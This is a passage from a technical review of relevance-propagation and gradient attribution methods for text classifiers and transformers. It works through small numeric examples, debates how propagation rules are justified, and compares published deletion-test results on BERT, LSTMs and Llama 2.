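A map that keeps only the share of the token embedding E does not add up to the output, because it leaves out the share of the position embedding P. In three image transformers, the share of P was 9% to 22% of the total. Ali and colleagues avoided this loss by scoring the sum of E and P, but their scores mix the word's meaning with its position.

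When a model encodes positions by rotating queries and keys, PA-LRP gives each position half the relevance of the rotated query plus half that of the rotated key, separately in every layer. Token content gets its relevance from AttnLRP's rules. A token's final score adds up its content and position relevance but keeps only the positive parts. Bakish and colleagues prove that their rules for positions inside attention conserve relevance, but the final scores do not conserve it and cannot show evidence against a class.

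Bakish and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny attention layer whose output depends only on positions. The query, key and value weights are all zero, the attention scores come from the distance between tokens, and every value equals the same bias. Earlier LRP rules assign both tokens zero relevance. This is fair for the words themselves, since any other two words would give the same output, and is misleading only if the reader takes it to mean that nothing in the input mattered.

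Position relevance can carry a lot of information. In deletion tests on film reviews, maps made from position relevance alone did nearly as well as AttnLRP on several measures.

### Rules for basic operations

DynamicLRP, a system by Lee and Millan Arias, has propagation rules for basic operations and applies them to the computation graph, the record of operations that deep learning software keeps for computing derivatives. A new architecture needs no new rules if it combines the same operations.

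When the backward pass reaches an operation whose inputs the graph does not store, such as an addition, DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise. It searches further back for stored values, recomputes the missing inputs from them, then divides the relevance and passes it through the operations it skipped.

Transformers complicate this search because each layer adds its input to its output, which creates two routes through the graph. The first route can need a value from the second while the second needs relevance from the first. DynamicLRP avoids this deadlock by letting the search run ahead of the usual order.

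Only 25 of the 31,465 operations in the 15 test models lacked a rule. Of these, 24 were the same array-splitting operation in Mamba, a language model without attention, and the other normalised weights in a speech model. On an image transformer, DynamicLRP was faster than the AttnLRP software (9.7 versus 6.0 images per second) but used more memory (1.6 versus 0.96 GB).

An operation counts as covered if it has at least one rule, so users still have to choose which rule to apply. Lee and Millan Arias themselves used AttnLRP's rules for Flan-T5 but not for RoBERTa, a BERT-style model, and they bypassed softmax for the image transformer.

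## Whether the choice of rule for each layer can be justified

Anyone who runs LRP has to choose a propagation rule for each layer, and published methods choose differently. The objection to this freedom has three premises:

1. Many rules satisfy conservation.
2. Different rules can give very different maps.
3. Nothing in the model determines which rule is right.

If all three hold, an LRP map depends partly on a decision that has nothing to do with the model.

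*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) describes two maps that satisfy conservation for every network but do not depend on how the network uses its inputs. One gives each input an equal share of the output, and the other gives the whole output to the first input.

### One network, five maps

For the second premise, take the two-token network again, where h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(−x1 + 3·x2) and f = h1 − 2·h2 = 1. The ε-rule gives h1 a relevance of 3 and h2 a relevance of −2. Suppose we keep these values and change only the rule that passes them down to "great" and "slow":

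- **Positive rule**: divides relevance in proportion to the positive contributions and ignores the negative ones.
- **γ-rule**: counts each positive contribution 1 + γ times when the unit's total is positive, so it lies between the ε-rule (γ = 0) and the positive rule (γ very large).
- **w²-rule**: divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

| Rule in the first layer | "great" | "slow" | Sum |
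|---|---|---|---|
| ε-rule | 8 | −7 | 1 |
| γ-rule with γ = 1 | 4.4 | −3.4 | 1 |
| Positive rule | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| w²-rule | 2.2 | −1.2 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Under the positive rule, "great" gets all of h1's relevance because it is the only token that raises h1, and "slow" gets all of h2's. The map therefore does not show that "slow" lowers h1 and "great" lowers h2.

Comparing the maps with the leave-one-out scores of 7 and −3 doesn't settle which is better, because the ε-rule is off by 1 for "great" and 4 for "slow", while the positive rule is off by 4 for "great" and 1 for "slow".

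The rule for linear layers outside attention can matter more than the rules for attention. Achtibat and colleagues compared LRP variants on an image transformer using a deletion test, where higher scores are better. CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the ε-rule in the linear layers outside attention and 6.06 with the γ-rule there. AttnLRP, which also used the γ-rule in those layers, scored 6.19.

### Deep Taylor Decomposition

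The third premise is the contested one. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that earlier rules were chosen mainly by heuristics, and they propose Deep Taylor Decomposition to derive rules from a general principle.

The principle is to explain an output by comparison with a root point, a similar input for which the output is zero. For an image of a building, a good root point would be the same image with only the building blurred out. A first-order Taylor expansion then approximates the output by a sum with one term per input:

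Rᵢ = (derivative of f with respect to xᵢ, taken at the root) · (xᵢ − root value of xᵢ).

Finding a good root for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible. Deep Taylor Decomposition therefore looks for a separate root for each hidden unit, which is easy. For h1, any point where 2·x1 − x2 = 0 will do. Three such points lead to three of the rules above:

| How to reach a root from (2, 1) | Root | "great" | "slow" | Resulting rule |
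|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink both embeddings to zero | (0, 0) | 4 | −1 | ε-rule |
| Shrink only the embedding that raises h1 | (0.5, 1) | 3 | 0 | Positive rule |
| Go to the nearest root | (0.8, 1.6) | 2.4 | 0.6 | w²-rule |

Each pair of scores adds up to 3, the value of h1. Choosing a rule has become choosing a root.

Montavon and colleagues choose the root according to which values a layer's inputs can take. If the inputs can take any value, they use the nearest root, which gives the w²-rule. Inputs from a ReLU can't be negative, but the nearest root might contain negative values, so they use the positive rule instead. A third rule covers pixels, which have a minimum and maximum value.

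This criterion works poorly for text. Embeddings contain positive and negative numbers, so it would select the w²-rule for the first layer. But the w²-rule splits a unit's relevance according to the weights alone, so h1 would give 80% of its relevance to the first token and 20% to the second whatever the words were. The nearest root also depends on the scale of the embeddings. If we double the embedding of "great" and halve its weights, the network computes the same output, but the w²-rule gives each token half of h1's relevance. The early LRP work on newsgroup posts used the ε-rule instead.

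Montavon and colleagues also require that no score be negative, which assumes that nothing in the input counts against the class. This assumption doesn't suit film reviews, which can contain both praise and criticism. The two-token network already violates the requirement in its hidden layer, where h2 has a relevance of −2.

### What the Taylor argument leaves open

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the theory does not justify the rules derived from it. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only within a linear region, a connected set of inputs with the same gradient. They prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge the region in which a root may lie.

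The practical rules contain no step that keeps the roots inside this region. Sixt and Landgraf computed the roots for four rules, including the positive rule and the w²-rule, on 1,000 random inputs to a small three-layer network with random weights. For every rule, some roots lay where the gradient differed from the gradient at the input. Some roots had the same network output as the input, so comparing the two could not explain the output. One such network is enough to refute a general guarantee, but we can't infer from it how often the rules fail in a trained classifier.

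Sixt and Landgraf then consider how the roots may depend on the input:

- **The roots stay constant for small changes in the input.** The scores then take the form of the gradient times the difference between input and root. With a root of zero, this is Gradient×Input.
- **The roots move with the input.** The derivative of the root then enters the formula for the layer below, and a user who controls how the root moves can obtain any map at all.

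Fixing one criterion, such as the nearest root, would give a single map, but neither the Taylor theorem nor later advice from the same research group supplies that criterion. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2019 overview of LRP, also led by Montavon, that advises users to ask people which kind of explanation they find most understandable, which selects for plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Smooth activation functions would remove the restriction to linear regions, but Sixt and Landgraf show that every layer would then add a higher-order derivative, and it is unclear how these derivatives behave in long chains.

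### What AttnLRP's derivations assume

Achtibat and colleagues derive AttnLRP's rules within the same framework and assume, for simplicity, that the reference point is constant. Each rule multiplies an input by a derivative taken at that point. If these products don't add up to the layer's output, the rule can keep the remainder as a hidden bias, drop it or distribute it among the inputs.

| Operation | Reference point | Remainder |
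|---|---|---|
| Softmax | The actual input | Kept as a hidden bias |
| Product | The actual input | Dropped or shared equally |
| LayerNorm and RMSNorm | Zero | Dropped or shared equally |

For the product 2·3, Gradient×Input gives each factor a score of 6, which leaves a remainder of −6. Sharing that remainder equally reduces each score to 3. No single reference point would work for all three operations. If the reference point were zero, both derivatives of a product would be zero, so neither factor would receive any relevance. Using the actual input instead would make the normalisation layers lose nearly all their relevance.

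Achtibat and colleagues treat the remainders differently because products and normalisation layers, unlike softmax, return zero when all their inputs are zero. This is a property of the operations, so the choice isn't arbitrary. It still leaves some freedom in choosing a rule, since they offer two other treatments of softmax for image transformers in the same paper. One is a version of the positive rule, which can raise test scores, and the other is to skip softmax as CP-LRP does, which is faster.

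They also derive the equal split from Shapley values, which average each factor's effect over the orders in which the factors can be switched on. The derivation assumes that a factor is "off" when it equals 0. If "off" meant 1 instead, the same calculation would assign 2 to the factor of 2 and 3 to the factor of 3.

### Equivalent networks with different scores

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP's rule for products, unlike gradients, is not implementation invariant, so networks that compute the same function can get different maps. The paper's example multiplies x1 = 2, x2 = 3 and x3 = 4 to get 24.

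A network that computes (x1·x2)·x3 splits the relevance of 24 into 12 for x1·x2 and 12 for x3, then splits the 12 for x1·x2 into 6 for x1 and 6 for x2. A network that computes x1·(x2·x3) gives 12 to x1 and splits the other 12 between x2 and x3.

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either network | 24 | 24 | 24 |
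| Gradient×Input, either network | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero, either network | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The two networks have identical inputs and outputs, and neither learned where to place the brackets. No fact about the model seems to explain why x3 would be twice as important as x1 in one network and half as important in the other.

The ε-rule avoids this defect in networks where it equals Gradient×Input, because it then has the gradient's implementation invariance. Sharing the biases equally removes that invariance, because adding a hidden unit that has no effect on the output changes the shares.

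You and colleagues also tested for the problem in a trained network. They used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, so the query, key and value matrices can be multiplied as (Q·K)·V or Q·(K·V) with the same result. They trained the network to recognise handwritten digits in 14 by 14 pixel images, with 85% accuracy, and computed maps for both orders using the same weights.

| Method | Correlation between the two networks' maps | Correlation with leave-one-out |
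|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 |

Integrated Gradients passes the invariance test perfectly, yet its scores still differ from those of leave-one-out. Invariance is a weak requirement, since a method that gave every pixel the same score would also meet it. The sign of −0.37 is hard to interpret because You et al. first divided each map by the sum of its scores, which reverses all the signs when that sum is negative.

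In standard attention, the softmax between the two products prevents this regrouping, so You and colleagues only suggest that the problem extends to standard attention. But a similar ambiguity does arise in Llama 2's feed-forward layers, which multiply a value u by SiLU(z) = z·sigmoid(z). If the product has a relevance of 24, AttnLRP gives 12 to u and 12 to z. If the software instead multiplied u by sigmoid(z) first and then by z, the same rules would give 6 to u and 18 to z.

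### Rules that ignore the later layers

Scrambling the weights of the classifier's last layer should change a faithful map, since that layer determines the prediction. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) found that doing so barely changes the maps from several propagation methods.

Their explanation begins with the positive rule, under which each layer passes down only non-negative shares. Suppose unit A passes 80% of its relevance to the first unit below and 20% to the second, while unit B passes 40% and 60%, and every layer repeats this pattern. If all the relevance starts at A, the first unit in the layer reached has 80% after one step, 72% after two and about 69% after three. If it all starts at B, the figures are 40%, 56% and about 62%. The gap shrinks to 40% of its previous size at every layer, and after ten layers it is about 0.01 percentage points. By then, where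 the relevance started has practically no effect on the map.

Sixt and colleagues prove that products of such non-negative matrices generally converge in this way. The later layers can then change only the overall scale of the map, and software removes that difference when it normalises the scores for display. With the positive rule, one image classifier's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

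The paper's abstract lists LRP among the methods that fail, but the results differ by rule. Sixt and colleagues tested two large image classifiers and a small one on 200 images. They propagated random relevance vectors from the final layer back towards the input and measured how closely the vectors aligned along the way.

| Rule | Does it ignore the later layers? |
|---|---|
| Positive rule | Yes, by proof and in tests |
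| Other Deep Taylor rules, such as the w²-rule | Yes, by proof |
| αβ-rule with α = 2, β = 1 | Yes, in tests |
| αβ-rule with α = 5, β = 4 | Less strongly, but the maps are noisy |
| ε-rule with ε near zero | No |

The αβ-rule distributes α times the relevance among the positive contributions and subtracts β times the relevance through the negative ones. Under the ε-rule, negative shares keep the vectors from aligning.

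This criticism therefore does not apply to most of the LRP results on text in this report. The newsgroup and LSTM classifiers used the ε-rule in their linear layers, and AttnLRP does the same in language models. The criticism may apply to some other methods for text. According to Achtibat and colleagues, a 2021 LRP method for translation transformers by Voita, Sennrich and Titov uses the positive rule for the matrix products in attention. Recurrent networks would be especially vulnerable under such rules, because relevance starts at the last token and must pass through one more step to reach each earlier token. Sixt and colleagues expect convergence in these networks but did not test it.

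Arras, Osman and Samek offered a partial defence in 2022. They applied the positive rule to a network that answers questions about images, found that the maps highlighted the right objects, and suggested that the problem might become serious only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network to 93.47% accuracy and compared 1,000 maps. Asking a different question changed the maps, but explaining a wrong answer instead of the right one hardly changed them.

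The network combines the question with every region of the image before its later layers, so the question can affect the map even if those layers do not. A map can therefore highlight the right object without explaining why the network chose its answer. The same could happen in a text classifier whose lower layers single out emotional words, because a map that highlighted those words would look right for either "positive" or "negative".

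### Standard forms, recipes and test scores

One way to address the invariance problem is to convert equivalent networks to a standard form before running LRP. You et al. describe how researchers do this for image classifiers with BatchNorm, a layer that rescales values by constants once training is over. The researchers merge BatchNorm and the neighbouring convolution into one linear layer. For the three-factor product, the standard form could be a single operation with three inputs. AttnLRP's rule would then assign each input a relevance of 8, however the product was originally bracketed.

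LayerNorm's divisor depends on the text, so it can't be merged into fixed weights in this way. You et al. suggest treating larger blocks of attention as one unit but leave the method for future work. A standard form would guarantee that equivalent networks get equal scores, but it wouldn't prove that the scores are right, because someone still has to choose the form and the rule for it.

Users can also adopt a fixed, published combination of rules. A common one for image classifiers applies the ε-rule to the final fully connected layers and the αβ-rule to the convolutional layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used such a combination, with ε = 1, on microscope images of tissue.

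Choosing the recipe in advance prevents users from trying different rules until they get a map they like. But when Sixt and colleagues tested such a recipe, the later layers of one network could only brighten or dim whole regions of the map, and in a deeper network the convergence remained. Sixt and Landgraf say the recipe's partial success depends on convolutional networks mixing little information between distant parts of an image. Transformers mix information between distant tokens in every attention layer, so there is little reason to expect the recipe to transfer to text.

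**Choosing by test score.** Achtibat and colleagues say that γ must be tuned to the model and dataset, and they cite earlier work that did this by grid search. For language models, they use the ε-rule in all linear layers because they saw no noise in the maps. They also compared rules separately for each kind of layer. On film reviews with Llama 2, replacing CP-LRP's rules with AttnLRP's in only the attention layers raised the deletion score from 1.72 to 2.09, and using AttnLRP's rules everywhere raised it to 2.50.

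Such comparisons can expose bad rules, but if researchers choose the rules that score highest on a deletion test, a high score on that test is no longer independent evidence that the maps are faithful. Tuning on some texts and testing on others guards against settings that score well by chance, but the chosen rules still reflect any flaws in the test. Different tests can also favour different rules. On BERT, You and colleagues found that CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did, although AttnLRP did slightly better on one of their deletion tests.

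The circularity is harmless if the user wants LRP only as a fast estimate of something measurable, such as leave-one-out scores, because the user can then check the rules against those measurements on a sample of texts. It is a problem for the stronger claim that LRP reveals contributions that removal tests can't measure.

Testing rules on networks whose correct attributions are known avoids the circularity. Tests on LSTMs trained to add two numbers ruled out three of the four gate rules without relying on a deletion test. This result may not carry over to other networks, since splitting a product's relevance equally between its factors failed on those LSTMs but works well in AttnLRP.

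The third premise is therefore too strong, because the model and the test results can rule out many choices. However, no known argument determines which rule to use at every layer of a transformer.

### Gradient methods leave choices open too

Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Gradient methods, for example, require a choice of norm, reference and noise level, and researchers tune some of these by test score as well. Achtibat and colleagues searched noise levels from 0.01 to 0.25 for SmoothGrad before comparing it with AttnLRP, so the circularity affects both methods in that comparison.

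A user of gradients makes a few choices that apply to the whole network, but picking one of three LRP rules for each of 12 layers allows 531,441 combinations. Once the user has chosen the logit and the embeddings, the gradient is a definite property of the function, even if sensitivity isn't what the user wanted to measure, whereas an LRP score is defined only by the rules that produce it. Sarpong and Commey want studies to report the assumptions behind their maps, which for LRP would mean listing the rule for every kind of layer, the value of ε or γ, and the treatment of biases.

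## Deletion tests and what they show about the two methods

Most comparisons of relevance maps work by deleting tokens. If a map correctly ranks the tokens that a classifier relied on, removing the top-ranked ones should change the output quickly, while removing the bottom-ranked ones should barely lower it. Researchers also use these tests to choose LRP rules. Published results for text classifiers conflict, partly because few studies compare the same methods.

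### Removing tokens in two orders

In a deletion test, the researcher sorts the tokens by their relevance scores for the full text, removes them one at a time or in batches, and plots the model's output (or its accuracy over many texts) after each removal. If the scores are good, the curve falls steeply when the most relevant tokens are removed first. When the least relevant are removed first, it stays flat for a long time, or rises if the lowest-ranked tokens are evidence against the class.

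In the small network from the earlier sections, f is 1 when the input contains both "great" and "slow", −6 after deleting "great", 4 after deleting "slow" and 0 after deleting both. Gradient×Input and the ε-rule give "great" a score of 8 and "slow" a score of −7, so they rank "great" first. The squared gradient is 16 for "great" and 49 for "slow", so it ranks "slow" first.

| Map | f, most relevant first | f, least relevant first | Area between the curves |
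|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input or ε-rule | 1, −6, 0 | 1, 4, 0 | 3.3 |
| Squared gradient | 1, 4, 0 | 1, −6, 0 | −3.3 |

The area between the curves is the average height of the least-relevant-first curve minus the average height of the most-relevant-first curve. A higher value is better, and a random order scores zero on average. Achtibat and colleagues took this measure from earlier work that proposed it as a more robust alternative to a single curve.

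A deletion test uses a method's scores only to rank the tokens. The gradient norm and its square give the same ranking, so they always do equally well, as Arras and colleagues noted in 2016. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the result either, so we can't use a deletion test to check whether LRP's scores are the right size or whether conservation is useful.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two measures from a 2020 benchmark called ERASER, use a selected group of tokens, such as the k highest-scoring ones:

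- **Comprehensiveness**: the output for the full text minus the output with the selected tokens removed. Higher is better.
- **Sufficiency**: the output for the full text minus the output for the selected tokens alone. Lower is better.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are normally calculated from the probability of the predicted class. If we use f instead, selecting "great" gives a comprehensiveness of 1 − (−6) = 7 and a sufficiency of 1 − 4 = −3. Selecting "slow" gives a comprehensiveness of −3 and a sufficiency of 7.

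The two measures can give conflicting results when evidence is redundant. In the review from the section on saturation, either "dreadful" or "awful" was enough for the full "negative" score. If an explanation selects only "dreadful", its sufficiency is a perfect 0, but its comprehensiveness is also 0 because "awful" remains after the deletion.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each be calculated from a point on one of the two deletion curves. Sufficiency is measured by keeping only the top k tokens, which is the same as deleting all the others, starting with the least relevant. Averaged over every possible k, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency equals the area between the curves.

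### What a drop in the output can mean

A review with half its words missing is unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in the classifier's output may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of evidence. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which models' confidence instead stayed high after most of the input was removed, even though the remaining words made no sense to people.

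Deleting words damages the text, and one way to address this is to delete very few. In 2019, Arras and colleagues removed at most three words from sentences of at least ten. Another way is to compare deletion guided by each map with random deletion, which also damages the text. Measuring the area between the curves for two deletion orders goes further, because any damage that both orders cause equally cancels out.

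However, the two orders may not cause equal damage. Suppose a map ranks all the content words above all the function words. Deleting from the top leaves a string like "the of and it", while deleting from the bottom leaves the content words, which still convey much of the meaning. A classifier may classify the content words much more accurately, whichever words it relied on in the full text.

The second problem is that only some methods give signed scores. When a test deletes the least relevant tokens first, a signed method starts with words that count against the class, and removing them raises the output. An unsigned method can't distinguish these words from ones that strongly support the class, so it starts with words that have no effect. The squared gradient's area of −3.3 in the small network comes entirely from its lack of signs, because it correctly identifies "slow" as influential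 and so ranks it first. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that signs partly explain LRP's lead over the squared gradient.

Signs are useful information, but if LRP outperforms gradients only because its scores are signed, the result doesn't show that LRP is better at finding influential words. Gradient×Input is a better comparison for testing this because its scores are also signed. Researchers can also sort words by absolute score, as Ali and colleagues did in one of their two tests.

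The third problem is how the test removes a token. Gradient×Input and the ε-rule implicitly compare each embedding with zero. For a linear network, You and colleagues show that the ε-rule's scores exactly equal the leave-one-out scores when removal means setting the input to zero. A test that zeroes embeddings therefore favors these methods, because it measures the quantity they are designed to approximate.

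The results of such a test also depend on the arbitrary choice of zero point. In the shifted version of the small network, which gives the same output for the text, zeroing "great" lowers f by 9 instead of 7, and zeroing "slow" raises it by 4 instead of 3.

The results on text don't all depend on zeroing embeddings. Arras et al. (2019) deleted words and joined up the rest of the sentence, and got similar results when they zeroed the embeddings instead. Ali et al. replaced words with the unknown-word token, and You et al. blocked attention to the removed token. All these tests favoured LRP over the alternatives in those studies, though each makes the text unnatural in its own way.

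### Newsgroup posts and film reviews

In 2016, Arras and colleagues ran a deletion experiment on the convolutional newsgroup classifier, using 4,963 test posts of at least 100 tokens. They deleted words by zeroing their embeddings and always explained the post's true class. For correctly classified posts, they removed the most relevant words first. For misclassified posts, they removed the least relevant words first and checked whether accuracy rose.

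LRP did best in both experiments. On the correctly classified posts, deleting words in LRP's order reduced accuracy fastest, followed by the squared gradient's order and then random order. On the misclassified posts, deleting words in LRP's order raised accuracy, while deleting the words with the smallest squared gradients had less effect than deleting words at random.

The result is weaker evidence for LRP than it looks, because the experiment left out Gradient×Input, which is nearly the same as LRP in that network. The experiment mainly shows that a signed product of gradient and embedding ranks words better than a squared gradient. The sign also matters in the first experiment, because the squared gradient can rank a word highest even when that word is evidence against the class.

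The 2019 study by Arras and colleagues tested both gradient methods and used an LSTM, for which LRP and Gradient×Input differ. The LSTM sorted film-review sentences into five sentiment classes with 46.3% accuracy. The researchers deleted one, two and three words from each of 1,849 sentences and combined the changes in accuracy into one number per method. They scaled the results so that random deletion scores 0 and leave-one-out, measured by the probability of the class, scores 100.

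| Method | Correct sentences, most relevant first | Misclassified sentences, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient×Input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, half each | −3 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out, logit | 96 | 50 |
| Leave-one-out, probability | 100 | 100 |

Here LRP's lead over Gradient×Input can't come from signed scores, since both methods produce them. The standard deviations reach 16 points in the first column, so the 31-point gap is fairly convincing, but the small differences among the top methods aren't meaningful. LRP also came close to leave-one-out's results with far less computation.

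The choice of gate rule mattered more than the choice between LRP and gradients. Three of the four versions of LRP did worse than the squared gradient on correctly classified sentences, and two of them were no better than random. Signal-take-all's ranking agrees with the arithmetic test, where the right answer was known, so its deletion result wasn't just due to some quirk of the rule.

On misclassified sentences, LRP scored 49, and leave-one-out scored almost the same when it used the logit. To correct a wrong prediction, the true class has to overtake the others, and one class's logit carries no information about the others. LRP's low score therefore seems to come from explaining a single logit, not from a fault in its estimate of that logit. Explaining the difference between two logits should help.

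### Joining documents instead of deleting words

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, tested explanation methods without deletion. Their first test joins random fragments of different documents into a hybrid document. If the classifier assigns the hybrid to Middle East politics, for example, a method scores a hit when the word it ranks as most relevant to that class comes from a post about Middle East politics.

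For one such hybrid, the gradient norm gave its highest score to "denominational", which came from a different fragment, so the result counted as a miss. The test's assumption holds only on average, because a classifier may respond to a misleading word in the wrong fragment, in which case a faithful map would also count as a miss.

The second test uses verb agreement, which Arras, Puri and colleagues later also used to test transformers. A method scores a hit only if it gives the verb's subject the highest score. In "the link provided by the editor above", for example, it should choose "link" over "editor".

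For the document test, Poerner and colleagues trained five networks on newsgroup posts and five on restaurant and business reviews. They compared LRP with eight gradient methods, which covered every combination of three choices: the gradient's norm or its product with the embedding, a single gradient or Integrated Gradients, and the logit or the probability. Their version of LRP treated gates as fixed weights, which amounts to signal-take-all.

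LRP and DeepLIFT gave the most consistent results across both tests. LIMSSE, which the researchers proposed themselves, did best on hybrid documents. It runs the classifier on 3,000 short pieces of the text and fits a linear model to the outputs, so it takes far more computation than a backward pass.

These tests use only the highest-scoring word, so signed methods lose the advantage they have at the bottom of the ranking. They still have an advantage at the top, because the gradient norm may rank a word first even when it strongly opposes the predicted class. On the convolutional networks, LRP and Gradient×Input for the logit should give almost the same maps, so any real difference between them must come from the recurrent networks.

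### Transformers from 2021 to 2025

LRP's advantage over gradient methods did not at first carry over to BERT. Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, fine-tuned the model on four sentiment datasets and deleted the most relevant words from correctly classified texts. Accuracy fell in much the same way whether the words were ranked by gradient norm, Gradient×Input or LRP. Ranking them with a method that traces attention weights back through the layers had about the same effect as deleting words at random.

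Two features of the experiment could explain the tie. First, Wu and Ong dropped the signs of all the scores, using norms for the gradient methods and absolute values for LRP. Second, their version of LRP used ordinary derivatives to pass relevance through attention layers, a step that CP-LRP later replaced because it breaks conservation. The tie is evidence against that version of LRP on BERT, but not against the later rules.

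In 2022, Ali and colleagues compared CP-LRP with Gradient×Input on seven text datasets. Their first test replaces every token in a text with the unknown-word token, then restores the original tokens, starting with the most relevant. The resulting curve is the least-relevant-first curve in reverse. The score is the average probability of the correct class, so higher is better.

The second test removes the tokens with the smallest absolute scores first and measures the squared change in the logits, so a smaller change is better. Because the test ignores the signs of the scores, it checks only whether a method separates influential tokens from unimportant ones.

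| Dataset | Restoring: random | Restoring: Gradient×Input | Restoring: CP-LRP | Removing: random | Removing: Gradient×Input | Removing: CP-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.673 | 0.920 | 0.939 | 2.16 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.664 | 0.847 | 0.908 | 3.97 | 2.10 | 1.56 |
| Tweets, emotion | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.750 | 4.25 | 2.09 | 1.47 |
| Tweets, hate | 0.640 | 0.772 | 0.838 | 9.12 | 6.69 | 4.88 |
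| Tweets, sentiment | 0.484 | 0.651 | 0.713 | 2.87 | 1.41 | 1.23 |
| Dialogue, sentiment | 0.460 | 0.591 | 0.635 | 2.54 | 1.57 | 1.48 |
| Dialogue, emotion | 0.432 | 0.529 | 0.606 | 1.92 | 1.43 | 1.08 |

CP-LRP beat Gradient×Input in all 14 comparisons, though often by less than Gradient×Input beat random order. In the restoring test, CP-LRP's improvement over random order was a third larger than Gradient×Input's on film-review sentences, but only about 8% larger on full film reviews. The removing test strengthens the case for CP-LRP because its advantage there doesn't depend on the signs of the scores.

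The gap was much wider in a large language model. In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues measured the area between the curves for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on film reviews and on predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles.

| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
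| Attention weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The uncertainties are about 0.05 for the reviews and 0.15 for Wikipedia, so Gradient×Input was barely better than random. That fits the relevance collapse that Ali and colleagues found in normalisation layers, since a large model has many of these layers. Averaging gradients around the input helped little, but averaging them along a path from a reference helped a lot.

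A method that multiplies attention weights by their gradients and combines them across layers beat CP-LRP on Wikipedia and nearly matched it on reviews. Without the gradients, the same method scored −0.64 on reviews, which is worse than random, so the gradients seem to provide the information about which class the tokens support.

### When leave-one-out is the yardstick

You et al. (2025) tested how well the two LRP methods reproduce leave-one-out scores. They fine-tuned BERT on short film-review sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). They then correlated each map with the leave-one-out scores for the predicted logit and ran deletion tests in both orders.

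| Dataset and method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST: leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| SST: Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| SST: AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| SST: CP-LRP | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| IMDB: leave-one-out | 1.00 | 2.20 | −0.94 | 3.14 |
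| IMDB: Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 1.98 | 2.70 | −0.72 |
| IMDB: AttnLRP | 0.25 | 3.72 | −2.64 | 6.36 |
| IMDB: CP-LRP | 0.26 | 3.73 | −3.02 | 6.75 |

On the short sentences, CP-LRP agreed much better with leave-one-out, and AttnLRP did slightly better on deletion. On the full reviews, however, the correlations with leave-one-out were almost equal, and CP-LRP had the larger separation. AttnLRP's clear advantage on Llama 2 therefore does not extend to BERT.

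You and colleagues attribute the low correlation of AttnLRP to its rule for softmax. When they replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's one layer at a time, agreement improved most in the middle and later layers. They suggest that the correlation is low because softmax assigns equal weights even when nothing in the input justifies them, and because AttnLRP's rule is a local approximation that can miss the large effect of removing a whole token.

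Their correlations may be too low for some methods, because dividing each map by the sum of its scores can reverse its signs, as in their digit experiment. A few reversed maps would lower the average. This could partly explain why Integrated Gradients shows no correlation, although its poor deletion results suggest that it also worked poorly on this model.

Both LRP methods beat leave-one-out on the deletion test, by a factor of two on full reviews. This is the most surprising result in each half of the table, because leave-one-out scores come from actually removing tokens. Agreement with leave-one-out and success at deletion are therefore different goals, even though both involve removing tokens.

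The likely reason is redundancy. Long reviews contain many words that express the same verdict, so leave-one-out gives small scores to words such as "dreadful" and "awful" that matter a great deal together. LRP can avoid this in some networks.

This also limits how far we can generalise from the LSTM study, which set leave-one-out at 100. Leave-one-out is a sensible ceiling when the test deletes up to three words from a sentence, because its scores come from nearly the same operation, but other methods can beat it when the test deletes most of a long review.

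### Evidence in favour of the gradient norm

Atanasova and colleagues reached almost the opposite verdict on gradients. They tested CNNs, LSTMs and BERT on sentence pairs (does one sentence follow from the other?), film reviews and tweets. They masked the most relevant 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and computed the area under the performance curve. Lower is better. These are the results for BERT:

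| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Gradient norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
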